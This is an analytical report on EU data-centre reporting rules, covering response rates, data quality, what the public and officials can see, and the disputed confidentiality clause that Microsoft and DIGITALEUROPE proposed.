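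In its March draft annexes, the European Commission replaced the LAU code with a NUTS3 code, which identifies a larger statistical region. This would generally make the location field less useful for a facility register. In France, operators would give a site's département, which typically contains several hundred communes, instead of its commune. In Germany, a large city such as Frankfurt is a NUTS3 region by itself, so the change would make no difference there. An official with access to the record would still have the operator's contact details.

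The March draft also deleted all four traffic indicators, which would remove one of the few sources of evidence about what a site's computers are doing. The deletion would not by itself change the Directive, whose Annex VII lists data volumes among the information operators must publish.

The 2024 form has a separate figure for energy from back-up generators. The March draft also widened this figure to cover all non-renewable generation on the site, including generators in normal use, so an AI site running on its own gas turbines would report how much of its energy came from them.

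The draft replaced the drinking-water field with a freshwater field and used freshwater instead of total water in the WUE formula. The new formula also appears to have a units mistake. It divides cubic metres by kilowatt-hours, so the invented site's WUE of 0.4 would become 0.0004 if all its water were freshwater. The draft's best efficiency class covers everything up to 0.1, so practically every data centre would qualify for it. Linklaters gives the class limits in litres per kilowatt-hour, which is clearly what the Commission intended.

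The change to rack-level measurement came later, in the July draft, which according to Linklaters requires operators to measure IT energy at the rack instead of the PDU. Under the 2024 Regulation, most sites measure further from the equipment, at the UPS. For those sites, measuring at the rack would raise PUE, because the IT figure would no longer include losses between the UPS and the rack, while total energy would stay the same. If the invented site lost 3% of its IT energy on that path, its IT figure would fall from 140 to 135.8 GWh and its PUE would rise from 1.20 to about 1.24. Linklaters expects the change to improve PUE values, which contradicts this result if "improve" means lower.

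Rack-level meters could show an operator in detail where its AI equipment is and how hard it is working. But Linklaters describes a change in where operators measure total IT energy, and doesn't mention a requirement to submit figures for individual racks.

The rules on renewable energy came closest to requiring information about load over time. Under the March draft, guarantees of origin had to cover electricity produced in the same 15-minute periods as the data centre's consumption, where such detailed certificates were available. Operators would have needed power readings at similar intervals to match the certificates, but the form would still have collected only an annual total. Linklaters reports that in the July draft the Commission dropped time-matching from the basic certificate figure and kept it for a separate figure on new generating capacity.

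The March draft covered only renewable energy. The July draft adds parallel indicators for nuclear energy, which the label would show separately, according to Linklaters.

The March draft left the server-capacity and storage indicators unchanged. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that using data already reported avoids an additional burden on operators and Member States. That aim is sensible for a label, but it leaves little room for new questions about computing. Uptime Institute, which researches and certifies data centres, criticised the draft in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) for not addressing the efficiency of IT infrastructure.

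The September announcement was also about energy and water. The Brussels Times listed resource use, waste-heat reuse, on-site clean electricity and flexible power consumption among the factors in the scheme. According to Linklaters, the Commission's review under the July draft, due by 31 December 2028, could consider performance indicators for IT equipment. These might cover accelerators for the first time, but they could just as easily be another efficiency score that doesn't show how many accelerators a site has.

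## How many facilities report and how reliable the figures are

In the first reporting round, which closed in September 2024, 770 data centres reported. Consultants working for the Commission estimated that the EU had 2,199 data centres, which gives a response rate of 35%. Several versions of that rate have since appeared in the press, but none measures compliance, because nobody has counted the sites required to report.

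### The first round

Both numbers come from the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), the first of two technical reports by the consultancy EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) and Germany's Borderstep Institute. The report uses data received by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, when new figures were still coming in.

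The team estimated the number of data centres from Data Center Map, an online directory, and adjusted the count with figures from national associations and other industry sources. Operators choose whether to list their sites in the directory, so it has gaps. The total also includes sites below the 500 kW threshold. The team found no source that separates these from larger sites, and wrote that it therefore couldn't assess the scheme's success rate more accurately.

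Only 608 of the 770 reports came from sites above 500 kW. The other 162 came from smaller sites or from operators that gave no usable power figure. Many of the smaller sites are in Germany, where the national reporting threshold is 300 kW.

The true compliance rate would be 608 divided by the number of EU sites that meet the threshold. That would be 28% if all 2,199 sites met it and 51% if only 1,200 did. A larger site count would lower the rate. Fabbri (2026), in *Data centres*, put the EU total at almost 2,800 in August 2026, though some of those sites will have opened since the first round.

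Coverage varied enormously between countries.

| Member State | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share | Reporting more than 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 22 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 1 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 3 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 1 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 4 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 2 |
| Fourteen others | 545 | 127 | 23% | 6 |
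| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Germany supplied 44% of all the reports, and without it the response rate falls to 25%. Germany's own rate is 73%, but this depends on the directory used to count its data centres. Elsewhere, the same report uses a count of 529 from another directory, Cloudscene, which would lower the rate to 63%.

Estonia sent figures for three sites, but as ranges, so the team left them out. The team also wrote to authorities and industry associations in the countries with few or no reports. It got one reply, which also contained only ranges.

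### How the consultants checked the figures

The Commission removed the names from the records it gave the team, reduced each location to the country, and left out server capacity, storage and data traffic. The team therefore checked power, floor area, energy, water, heat and renewables. It could not check whether an entry had the right operator or municipality, which matter more to a facility register than water use does.

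The team first looked for blanks, and for zeros in fields where zero makes no sense. All operators gave an opening year, 98.8% gave a computer-room floor area, 96.9% gave total energy use and 93.9% gave installed power. The lowest shares were for energy from back-up generators (78.1%) and waste-heat temperature (73.2%).

It then compared fields with each other. In about 1% of reports, the reported energy use of the computing equipment was higher than that of the whole site. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute gave this as an example of the impossible values his team had to correct, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

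The check on installed power was much too easy to pass. It required only that the figure in kW not exceed the year's energy use in kWh, so any site that had run at full power for an hour would pass. About 21 sites still failed, almost certainly because their operators had used the wrong units.

In a better test, the team calculated four ratios for each site (power density, PUE, WUE and full-load hours) and flagged missing or unrealistic values. Full-load hours are the year's energy use divided by installed power. A year has 8,760 hours, so a result well above that means at least one of the two figures is wrong. Only 68.7% of sites passed the full-load hours test, the lowest share for any of the four ratios, and 183 failed.

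The team judged 76.8% of the reporting sites reliable and listed 151 as potentially unreliable. These figures are inconsistent if the base is all 770 sites, since 151 is 19.6% of 770, which would leave 80.4% reliable. That is probably the source of the 80% figure in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an investigation by Schmidt and Joyner published in April 2026. The 151 sites are also fewer than the 183 that failed on full-load hours alone, so a site could evidently fail that test and still count as reliable. For judging how large the sites are, 68.7% is the more relevant figure.

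A few errors greatly inflated the average installed power, which was 17,075 kW against a median of 1,287 kW. About 723 sites gave a power figure, so the average implies a total of roughly 12.3 GW. But all of Europe had only 10.5 GW of IT capacity in 2023, according to industry figures in Enlit World's *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. The reporting sites' computing equipment also used an average of 15.5 GWh a year, which is a constant draw of 1.8 MW, or about a tenth of the reported average capacity.

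Wrong units would explain this too. If the operator of a 5 MW site enters its power in watts, the database shows 5,000,000 kW, or 5 GW. Two such mistakes would add 10 GW to the total. An official who sorted the raw records by power to find the largest sites could see data-entry errors at the top of the list.

Automatically filtering out odd values without checking them could remove a new AI site from the data in the first year it reports. A large site that opens late in the year has high installed power but uses very little energy that year. If a 40 MW hall used 1.6 GWh before New Year, it would have 40 full-load hours, and the team described values below 50 as typical of unreliable entries. The team recognised this problem for PUE, where a site in its first months may already be running its cooling with hardly any servers installed, and recommended checking such cases against other information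 before discarding them.

### The second and third rounds

The second technical report, *Assessment of Next Steps to Promote the Energy Performance and Sustainability* (Hinterholzer, Hintemann and colleagues, 2025), contains little on whether participation improved. It draws on reports from over 700 facilities, most likely the same first-round data. Besides the rating scheme, it mainly covers better data checks and minimum performance standards.

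In the second reporting round, which covered 2024, the Netherlands published reports for 104 data centres, 24 more than the year before, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). That is 57% of the 184 data centres that the Dutch Data Center Association counts, but only 36% of the 289 that Cloudscene lists.

More operators reported, but many left out the important figures. Uptime Institute found that 27% of the Dutch sites gave neither total nor IT energy use. These sites had 48% of the reported floor space, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as the sites that gave energy figures. A year later, Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) said that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round of reporting across the EU.

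*EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) reported that only half of the 770 data centres required to report in the third round, due in May 2026, had done so. The figure comes from an anonymous Commission official's remark to reporters, which Mereu credited to Euronews' *EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use* (2026).

Until the Commission publishes a count for 2026, the official's remark is weak evidence of a collapse in reporting. Taken literally, it means that about 385 sites reported in 2026, half as many as in the first round. But 770 is the number of sites that reported in 2024, including some that didn't have to, and not the number required to report. The official may have meant that about half of the sites required to report had done so, and the 770 figure may have been added later. Or the count may have been early, since it came four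 months after the deadline and first-round figures were still arriving after nine months.

The first-round percentage has also changed as others have repeated it. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* and the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* both give 36%, as do Schmidt and Joyner. Dividing 770 by 2,199 gives 35.0%, so the 36% may come from an earlier estimate of the total. Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* reports that about a third of operators submitted "complete" data, which overstates how complete the reporting was.

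| Claim | Source | Actual denominator | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% of EU data centres reported | European Commission | 2,199 estimated sites of all sizes | Some had no duty to report |
| 36% of eligible data centres reported | Schmidt and Joyner | Apparently the same estimate | "Eligible" suggests that all of them had to report |
| About one-third submitted complete data | Digital Watch | Apparently the same estimate | Many of the 770 reports had blanks |
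| Half of the 770 obliged sites reported in 2026 | Mereu | The sites that reported in 2024 | Leaves out every site that didn't report in 2024 |

### Why operators do not report

Governments are partly responsible for the failure. No Member State could give the consultants a full count of the data centres on its territory. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting it. A country that was slow to write the Directive into its own law might also have been unable to impose fines.

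Enforcement looks weak even where penalties exist. The consultants noted that some national schemes include penalties, but the Green Web Foundation, which tracks the energy use of digital services, knew of no consequences for operators that didn't report. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act allows fines of up to €100,000 for some breaches, and Germany has by far the highest response rate of the large countries. The threat of fines may have contributed to this, as may Germany's national reporting scheme. Public examples of authorities actually fining operators are hard to find.

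Colocation operators may also be unable to report on their tenants' servers, since contracts can forbid them to share that data. Uptime Institute (2025) called the requirement to collect computing and traffic figures from tenants "unworkable". The difficulty of getting tenants' data explains blank fields in reports better than it explains missing reports. Hinterholzer told reporters that the problem mainly affects IT data, and that figures for a site's electricity and water are easier to get.

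The reporting platform also discouraged some people. In a poll at a 2025 workshop, 75% of the 71 respondents rated their experience of the scheme as difficult or fairly difficult. In a much smaller survey, about 40% of respondents needed more than eight hours to report, often for several sites. That is inconvenient for a small firm, but a company that can build a 100 MW data centre can assign someone to the task for a day or two.

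Operators also have little reason to expect anyone to check their figures. The 2024 Regulation does not require an independent audit. When the consultants interviewed officials in 2025, the Commission's software had no automatic validation, although some national platforms blocked impossible values and used expert review for outliers. Digital Watch reports that there have been calls for stronger auditing, which would be needed anyway if the database were extended to AI facilities.

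The most disputed explanation is that operators fear publicity. People close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission internally believes operators might stop reporting, despite their obligation, if it published each site's figures. The two journalists countered that, according to the Commission's own statistics, most operators had failed to report even though the law kept their figures secret. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who studies the environmental footprint of AI, told them that the industry has "a real interest in keeping the numbers hidden".

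The low response rate shows that secrecy isn't enough to make operators report, but publishing the data could still lower the rate further. The closest thing to a test is the Netherlands, which publishes more than the other countries do. The number of reporting sites there rose by 30%, which counts against the Commission's fear that publication would discourage reporting. But operators of some of the largest sites left their energy use blank, so publication may lead operators to withhold the most sensitive figures even if they still report their sites. One country over two years is weak evidence, and the scheme was new enough that participation might have grown anyway.

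### Whether the missing sites are small or large

The consultants expected the first round of reporting to miss smaller company-owned data centres near the 500 kW threshold, and Hinterholzer described older and smaller sites as the least able to measure what the law requires. If only small sites were missing, their absence would barely affect a search for AI training facilities.

Electricity use suggests that large sites are among those that did not report. The reporting data centres used 19.8 GWh each on average, or about 15 TWh together, roughly a fifth of the 70 TWh that the IEA estimated for all EU data centres in 2024. If the 35% of sites that reported had included most of the big ones, their share of electricity should have been well above 35%. The comparison is rough, because the 70 TWh is for a later year and probably includes many server rooms too small to be listed in any directory.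 Unit errors may also have distorted the 15 TWh figure.

The country figures also suggest that reporting was incomplete. Ireland's data centres use about a fifth of the country's electricity, yet only 18 of them reported, four of them above 10 MW. Spain had only one reported site above 10 MW. Schmidt and Joyner describe the Spanish region of Aragón as a major European hub in which Amazon is investing heavily, although much of that capacity may have been added after 2023, the year the first reports covered.

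The database may include some large sites without showing their size. In the first round, 72 of the 770 sites were in no size band, mostly because they gave no power figure, and 31 of the 72 were Dutch. Only one Dutch site appeared in the band above 10 MW. A year later, the Dutch sites that did not report their energy use were larger than average, so the 31 may not have been small.

A search of the first-round records for sites above 10 MW would have returned 55 entries, 38 of them in Germany and France. Some of those might have been small sites whose reported power was too high because of misplaced zeros. The Commission had no list of large data centres that it could use to identify missing sites.

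## What the public can see, in the EU and in national registers

Article 5 of the European Commission's 2024 Regulation sets three levels of access to data centres' reports. The Commission can see every report in the database. Each Member State can see the reports for data centres on its own territory. The public can see only totals and averages, for each Member State and for the EU as a whole.

The Commission therefore already has a list of the data centres that have reported, with the owner, operator, municipality and installed IT power of each, except where operators left fields blank. Article 5 doesn't specify which Commission or national officials may see the reports, but the confidentiality clause requires the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual sites secret.

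Article 12 of the Directive also requires operators to publish information themselves, which gives the public a second source besides the database. National law has to implement this duty, so what the public can learn about a single site depends on the country.

### What the Commission publishes

Annex IV of the regulation lists the public information. For each Member State and for the EU, it consists of:

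- the number of reporting data centres and how many fall into each size category
- total installed IT power, total energy use and total water use
- average PUE, WUE, energy reuse factor and renewable energy factor, for all sites together and by type and size category

The size categories are 100–500 kW, 500 kW–1 MW, 1–2 MW, 2–10 MW and above 10 MW. The lowest is below the EU reporting threshold, so it should contain only sites that report under stricter national rules or by choice. The highest has no upper limit, so a 12 MW hall and a 500 MW AI campus fall into the same category. Annex IV includes no totals for server capacity, storage, floor area or data traffic. The public therefore cannot see server capacity, the only field that describes a site's processors, even as a national total.

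The averages give more weight to sites that use more energy. For PUE, the formula is:

average PUE = sum of (energy × PUE) ÷ sum of energy

If one site uses 100 GWh with a PUE of 1.2 and another uses 20 GWh with a PUE of 2.0, the simple average PUE is 1.6 and the average weighted by energy use is 1.33. The two sites' total energy divided by the energy used by their computing equipment is 1.29. The official method, which uses the weighted average, therefore slightly overstates how much of the sector's energy goes to cooling and losses.

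At Member State level, the Commission can publish an average for a type or size category only if at least three data centres in that category supplied data. In the first round, Spain and the Netherlands each had one site above 10 MW and Sweden had two, so the Commission couldn't publish an average for the top size band in any of these countries. The three-centre rule applies only to these breakdowns, not to the size distribution, the national totals or the averages for all of a country's sites. If only one data centre reported in a country, the national totals would be that site's exact power, energy and water figures.

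### How a total can reveal one site

Suppose that three data centres report in a small country, and that one is much larger than the others. The figures here are invented.

| | Installed IT power | Total energy | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.8 MW | 5 GWh | 1.6 |
| Site B | 1.6 MW | 10 GWh | 1.5 |
| Site C | 60 MW | 420 GWh | 1.2 |
| Published national figure | 62.4 MW | 435 GWh | 1.21 |

The public sees only the bottom row and the size distribution, which has one site in each of the 500 kW–1 MW, 1–2 MW and above 10 MW categories. An outsider can work out from the category limits that sites A and B together have between 1.5 and 3 MW, so site C must have between 59.4 and 60.9 MW.

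Its energy use takes one more step. If A and B were at the top of their categories, ran at full power all year and had a PUE of 2, they would use:

3 MW × 8,760 hours × 2 = 52.6 GWh

That leaves between 382 and 435 GWh for Site C. A more realistic guess puts A and B in the middle of their categories, running at half power with a PUE of 1.6:

2.25 MW × 0.5 × 8,760 hours × 1.6 = 15.8 GWh

This gives an estimate of 419 GWh for Site C, within 1% of the true figure. Because Site C uses 97% of the country's reported energy, the national PUE of 1.21 is also close to the site's own. Dividing 419 GWh by 1.21 and by the hours in a year gives an average computing load of about 40 MW. An outsider can therefore also work out that the site runs at roughly two-thirds of its installed power.

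A competitor that operates Site B can narrow the range by subtracting its own 10 GWh, which leaves 425 GWh for Sites A and C together. With the same limits as before, Site C used between 407 and 425 GWh. A company that runs both A and B can calculate Site C's energy use exactly.

To prevent this problem, statistical offices use tests such as the p% rule, under which they withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within a set margin, such as 10%. Here, the operator of Site B could attribute all 425 GWh to Site C and be wrong by only 1.2%. Annex IV has no such test. Whatever its reason, Estonia sent ranges for its three sites in the first round, which would have prevented an exact subtraction.

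Comparing two years can also reveal a new site. If a country's count of sites above 10 MW rises by one and its total installed power rises by 80 MW, a site of about that size has probably joined the database, though it may be an old site reporting for the first time. The figure for a site that opened partway through the year could be distorted. This method works best in small countries. One more site would be much harder to pick out in Germany, where 22 sites reported more than 10 MW in the first round.

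### The published EU figures

The first figures by country appeared in the consultants' report of July 2025. The European Commission now also publishes the aggregates on an online dashboard.

Aggregates released in April 2026 cover 776 data centres with about 6.4 GW of installed IT power and an average PUE of 1.36. They probably describe 2024, because reports on 2025 weren't due until May 2026. The first round covered almost as many sites, 770, but its raw data implied 12.3 GW, about twice as much power. The most likely explanation is that someone corrected or removed the entries with the wrong units.

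The average site in the new figures has 8.2 MW, while the median in the first round was 1.3 MW. A few very large sites probably account for most of the power, although errors could remain. The PUE is well below the European average of about 1.6 that Commission officials cited in March 2026. Weighting by energy explains part of the difference, because large sites tend to be more efficient. Operators with good figures may also be more willing to report.

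These totals cover only the sites that reported. If total power rises next year, the public won't be able to tell how much of the increase comes from construction and how much from better compliance.

### The Netherlands publishes site by site

The Netherlands publishes much more. Under a Dutch decree of April 2024, the operator of a data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must make its figures public by 15 May each year. Operators do this through an online form from the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) (Staatscourant, 2024), and the minister then passes the published figures to the Commission (Staatsblad, 2024; Staatscourant, 2024). The figures are therefore public before they reach the European database. This may be how the Dutch scheme fits with the confidentiality clause, which covers information that operators have communicated to the database.

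Under the Dutch arrangement, figures that operators withheld from the public were also missing from the Commission's own records, because RVO told operators that they could leave confidential figures off the form. In an internal memo, the Dutch economic affairs ministry acknowledged that the 2024 Regulation already required operators to submit everything (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Beantwoording Kamervragen*, 2026). Officials had wrongly thought that they needed to change national law first. The Green Web Foundation's *An E.E.D. update* assumes that the Commission received the withheld figures, but the ministry's account contradicts this for the first two reporting rounds.

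The minister explained the new procedure to parliament in April 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Klos*, 2026). From 2026, operators must submit every figure and mark the confidential ones. RVO sends the confidential figures to the Commission but doesn't publish them. A blank form now counts as a failure to report. An operator that submits one gets a warning letter with a new deadline, then notice of a periodic penalty if it misses that deadline too. The government will not demand the figures missing from 2024 and 2025, so the Commission's list will probably keep those gaps, including for large Google and Microsoft sites.

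In July 2026, RVO published the figures for 2025. According to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026), Microsoft's oldest large data centre in the Netherlands, a row of connected halls at Middenmeer, used 1.17 TWh that year, an average of about 134 MW. Anyone can now find this site's operator, location and energy use, which is most of what a facility register needs, apart from what the computers are used for.

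Other large operators, including Google, Equinix and EdgeConneX, did not make their data public. Hendrik Rood of the consultancy Stratix told the Dutch press that Google's data centres use even more power than Microsoft's, but the public has no reported figure to check his estimate against. Google's site at Eemshaven has nearly twice the floor area of the Middenmeer site, but floor area is a poor guide to power use.

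*Data centres now use 5% of Dutch electricity, CBS says* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that about 200 Dutch data centres used 5,664 GWh in 2025, and that about 50 of them used 5,289 GWh, or 93%. The Middenmeer site alone used roughly a fifth of the total. The other large sites averaged about 84 GWh each, and the 150 or so smaller ones averaged 2.5 GWh. A Dutch register with complete entries for those 50 large sites would be nearly as useful for finding large AI facilities as one with all 200.

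The Dutch Data Center Association's count leaves out the in-house data centres of banks, hospitals and other companies (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret*), so the gap between that count and RVO's list understates how many sites are missing. Of the 186 large sites operating in late 2025, only 44 had published their electricity use and 47 their water use, according to *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (The News International, 2026).

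Some entries also cover several sites or are confidential. Uptime Institute (2025) examined the Dutch forms from the first round and found that one colocation operator had put nine data centres into a single report. Colocation operators also told the institute that at least two very large cloud companies had instructed them to keep all data confidential for buildings where the company was the only tenant. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for AI training sites, because a developer that needs a whole building of accelerators may well be the sole tenant.

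Uptime Institute suggested that governments wanting to publish site data could remove the owner and location. This would protect the identity of an ordinary 2 MW site reasonably well, but it would do little for a site like Middenmeer, because very few buildings could match an anonymous Dutch entry of 1.17 TWh.

Swertz (2026), in a presentation on data-centre statistics, said the Dutch response in 2024 was low partly because individual figures were published, although more sites reported the following year. Swertz also expected the data to go only to the Commission from 2026, but RVO published site figures again in July 2026.

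### Germany has a register but less public detail

Section 14 of Germany's Energy Efficiency Act provides for a national register of data centres. In the first round, 335 sites reported under the Act's lower threshold of 300 kW, more than three times the number on the Dutch list a year later.

According to JD Supra's *Germany tightens energy efficiency requirements*, German lawmakers aimed to make data centres compete on energy performance by giving private and public buyers access to the register's data. In the original bill, which the Bundestag published in 2023, the government estimated that setting up the register would cost €200,000.

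Much less data has been public in Germany than in the Netherlands. In late 2025, the Green Web Foundation was still waiting for a German data portal, which it expected in early 2026, so it used the national total of 4.6 TWh from the consultants' report. It compared this with a German government estimate of 20 TWh and concluded that the roughly 30% of operators that hadn't reported must account for the missing three-quarters. That conclusion is too strong, because the 20 TWh also includes small IT installations that don't have to report. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that some large German sites were missing from the reported total.

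The German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2025) tested a prototype dashboard that gives some idea of what a public German register could contain. It showed electricity use, on-site generation and the number of data centres by size, and could group sites by the first two digits of their postcode, which divide Germany into fewer than a hundred areas. Grouping would hide most individual sites around Frankfurt, where many data centres stand close together. In a rural area with a single large site, it could reveal that site's figures, as in the three-site example. It is unclear from published descriptions whether the working register names individual data centres, so Germany cannot safely be counted as a country with open site data.

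The rules may also become less open. In April 2026, the German government consulted on a draft amendment to the Act. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) noted that the draft protects trade secrets more strongly, and called for abolishing the national reporting platform. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, wanted to keep the duty to inform customers about their energy use. Abolishing the platform would save German operators some work, because they would report directly to the European database, but it would also remove the obvious place to publish German site data.

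### Refusals elsewhere

Outside the Netherlands, asking governments for site data has mostly failed. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters spent a year filing freedom of information requests in all 27 Member States for the full set of indicators, and asked the Commission for a sample of its data. Gore-Langton reports that most requests were refused. Some governments said they didn't have the data, and others cited commercial confidentiality. The journalists have since filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

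A government that refuses to release data it holds could still use that data to find large sites. One that refuses because it really has no data would have to start by identifying the data-centre operators in its country, or ask the Commission for whatever they had reported to it directly.

The first-round data the Commission published for Ireland are national aggregates, with no sites named. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that a senior Commission figure had reminded national authorities in early 2025 of their duty to keep individual data confidential. The EU scheme therefore offers little help to an Irish resident who wants to know how much power a nearby data centre uses.

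Removing names may not be enough to get the data released either. After the Commission refused an earlier request on confidentiality grounds, Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, asked it in February 2026 for anonymised figures on individual data centres in Greece. But anonymised entries would be easy to match to buildings in a country with few large sites.

Outsiders can build a list of data centres without the official reports. *Europe’s data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains* (Schmidt and Joyner, 3 December 2026) gives estimates of energy use, water use and emissions for thousands of data-centre projects. Such a list can include sites that haven't opened yet, but its figures are estimates, and a project may end up smaller than planned or never open. An official with access to the European database could look for large sites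 that appear only in the journalists' list. The public can't make that comparison until labels for individual data centres start to appear in August 2027.

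## The confidentiality clause and the legal challenge to it

The Commission's first draft of the 2024 Regulation had no confidentiality clause. Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE proposed one during the consultation, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word as Article 5(5). Since April 2026, legal scholars and members of the European Parliament have argued that the clause breaches EU law and an international treaty.

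### Three versions of the rule

Under Article 12 of the Directive, operators must publish information about their data centres unless it is a trade secret or otherwise confidential. Article 12(3) limits publication to aggregated data, but this limit applies only to the European database.

The first draft of the 2024 Regulation, the European Commission's *First phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme* (2023), kept that arrangement. It opened national and EU aggregates to the public and gave officials access to the individual reports. It had no rule on whether officials could release a report on request. Its recitals described the database as a collection of figures that data centres had already "made public".

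| | Article 12 of the Directive | Draft of December 2023 | Final text of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' own publication | Required, except for secrets | Assumed in the recitals | Still mentioned in the recitals |
| Public view of the database | Aggregated | Aggregated | Aggregated |
| Individual reports held by officials | No special rule | No special rule | All confidential |

The last row matters because people can ask for documents that no authority has put online. Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 gives them a right to documents held by EU institutions, and Directive 2003/4/EC gives them a right to environmental information held by national authorities. Under the December draft, an official would have needed a reason to refuse such a request. The final clause refers to both laws and treats all information on individual data centres, in advance, as covered by their exceptions for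 commercial interests.

In recital 12 of the final regulation, the European Commission justifies the confidentiality clause by saying that the Directive protects trade secrets and makes the database public only in aggregated form, and "thus" everything reported must stay confidential. The conclusion is broader than either reason supports. The first covers only figures that are trade secrets, and the second covers what the database displays to the public, not how officials answer a request. Under recitals 6 and 7 of the same regulation, operators are still to "make public" the information they report. A site's annual electricity use could therefore be on its operator's website and remain confidential in the Commission's files.

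The clause binds the Commission and the Member States concerned, so an operator remains free to publish its own figures. It covers what operators send to the database, with no mention of building permits, grid applications or other records that authorities hold. It also doesn't stop the Commission from consulting the reports for its own work, although passing them to other authorities raises separate questions.

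### Where the wording came from

The Commission consulted the public on its draft from 11 December 2023 to 15 January 2024. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE each proposed the same new provision in response, classifying all information on individual data centres as confidential. The Commission adopted the regulation on 14 March with the provision almost unchanged. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, a joint investigation with the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, traced recital 12 to a Microsoft proposal as well.

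The matching text leaves little doubt about who wrote the clause, but it is weaker evidence of why the Commission accepted it. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by London barristers, points out that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE also asked for changes they didn't get, and that many others took part in the consultation. The Commission's explanatory memorandum mentions more than a hundred submissions over the whole preparation of the regulation, and amendments made after comments from Member States. Some governments may have wanted the clause too. The barristers looked for a more detailed public explanation of the clause and found none.

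The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, but declined to reply on the record. An EU official, speaking anonymously, said that the Commission had, as usual, analysed the many comments it received on the topic and adopted a text that reflected them. The Commission's claim is misleading because the December draft provided for aggregated publication but had no rule on requests for individual reports. Microsoft evidently read the draft the same way, because it asked for the clause out of concern that competitors and campaign groups could use access requests to obtain the data.

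Microsoft told the two journalists that it supports greater transparency and is taking steps to be more open, while protecting confidential business information. DIGITALEUROPE did not respond.

AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German association Bitkom have also used the clause to lobby Germany to treat data on individual sites as business secrets, arguing that this would bring German law into line with the EU's.

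### The arguments for and against secrecy

Microsoft gave the Commission a commercial reason and a security reason for confidentiality, both quoted by Landmark Chambers. The commercial reason is that a site's electricity use and data traffic reveal demand. A competitor that saw both rising in one city could conclude that the market there was growing and build its next data centre nearby.

This is a reasonable concern, and AI makes it more serious. If a site's power use tripled in a year, rivals could see how fast its developer was adding accelerators. The figures that would help an outsider find a training site are largely the ones a competitor would want. But the figures would be at least several months old when published, and some are less sensitive than others. A competitor would learn much less from the amount of heat a site supplies to a district heating network.

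On security, Microsoft argued that an attacker who knew a data centre's total bandwidth could work out how much internet traffic was needed to overwhelm it. The attacker could then use traffic figures for periods shorter than a month to see whether an attempt had worked. The company also warned that energy and traffic data could help attackers find strategically important sites, including discreet ones that hold government data.

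Part of this argument doesn't fit the database, because operators report traffic as an annual total, which can't show the effect of an attack in a particular week. The bandwidth argument may also soon stop applying, because the European Commission's March 2026 draft rating rules, *Establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), would delete the bandwidth and traffic fields.

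Hiding the location of a large commercial site also achieves little when outsiders can find it by other means. Schmidt and Joyner and their partners compiled their list of about 2,900 active and planned sites from commercial sources, planning documents, satellite images and other material, and an attacker could do much the same. The security argument is stronger for a government system in an unmarked building, which might not appear on any such list. Microsoft reasonably complained that the rules didn't make clear who decides whether a site qualifies for the defence exemption.

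Concerns like these could justify withholding some fields, or all the data on some sites, but they are a poor reason to withhold the water use of every data centre in the EU. In any case, Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission has not relied on the security exception in access law. The confidentiality clause refers only to commercial interests.

The case for disclosure rests mainly on local effects. Data centres used 20.7 TWh of electricity and more than 8 million m³ of water in 2025, up 26% and 52% from the year before, according to Commission figures in To Pontiki's *Η ΕΕ κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers* (2026), a Greek news report. Both totals come from incomplete reporting. People who live near a proposed extension can't tell from such totals how much water the existing site takes from their supply. Papaevangelou made this argument about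 Greece, which faces extremely high water stress.

Demand for the figures has grown along with opposition to new sites. *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that more than 100 groups were calling for a moratorium on new data centres and that protests were planned in 15 countries. This opposition probably makes companies keener on secrecy, but it also adds weight to the public interest in disclosure under access law.

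### The legal argument, step by step

The challenge starts from the public's right to environmental information under the Aarhus Convention. The EU has been a party since 2005, and its Member States are parties too. Landmark Chambers considers that the reports almost certainly contain environmental information under the treaty's definition, which covers factors such as energy, and activities likely to affect air, water or land.

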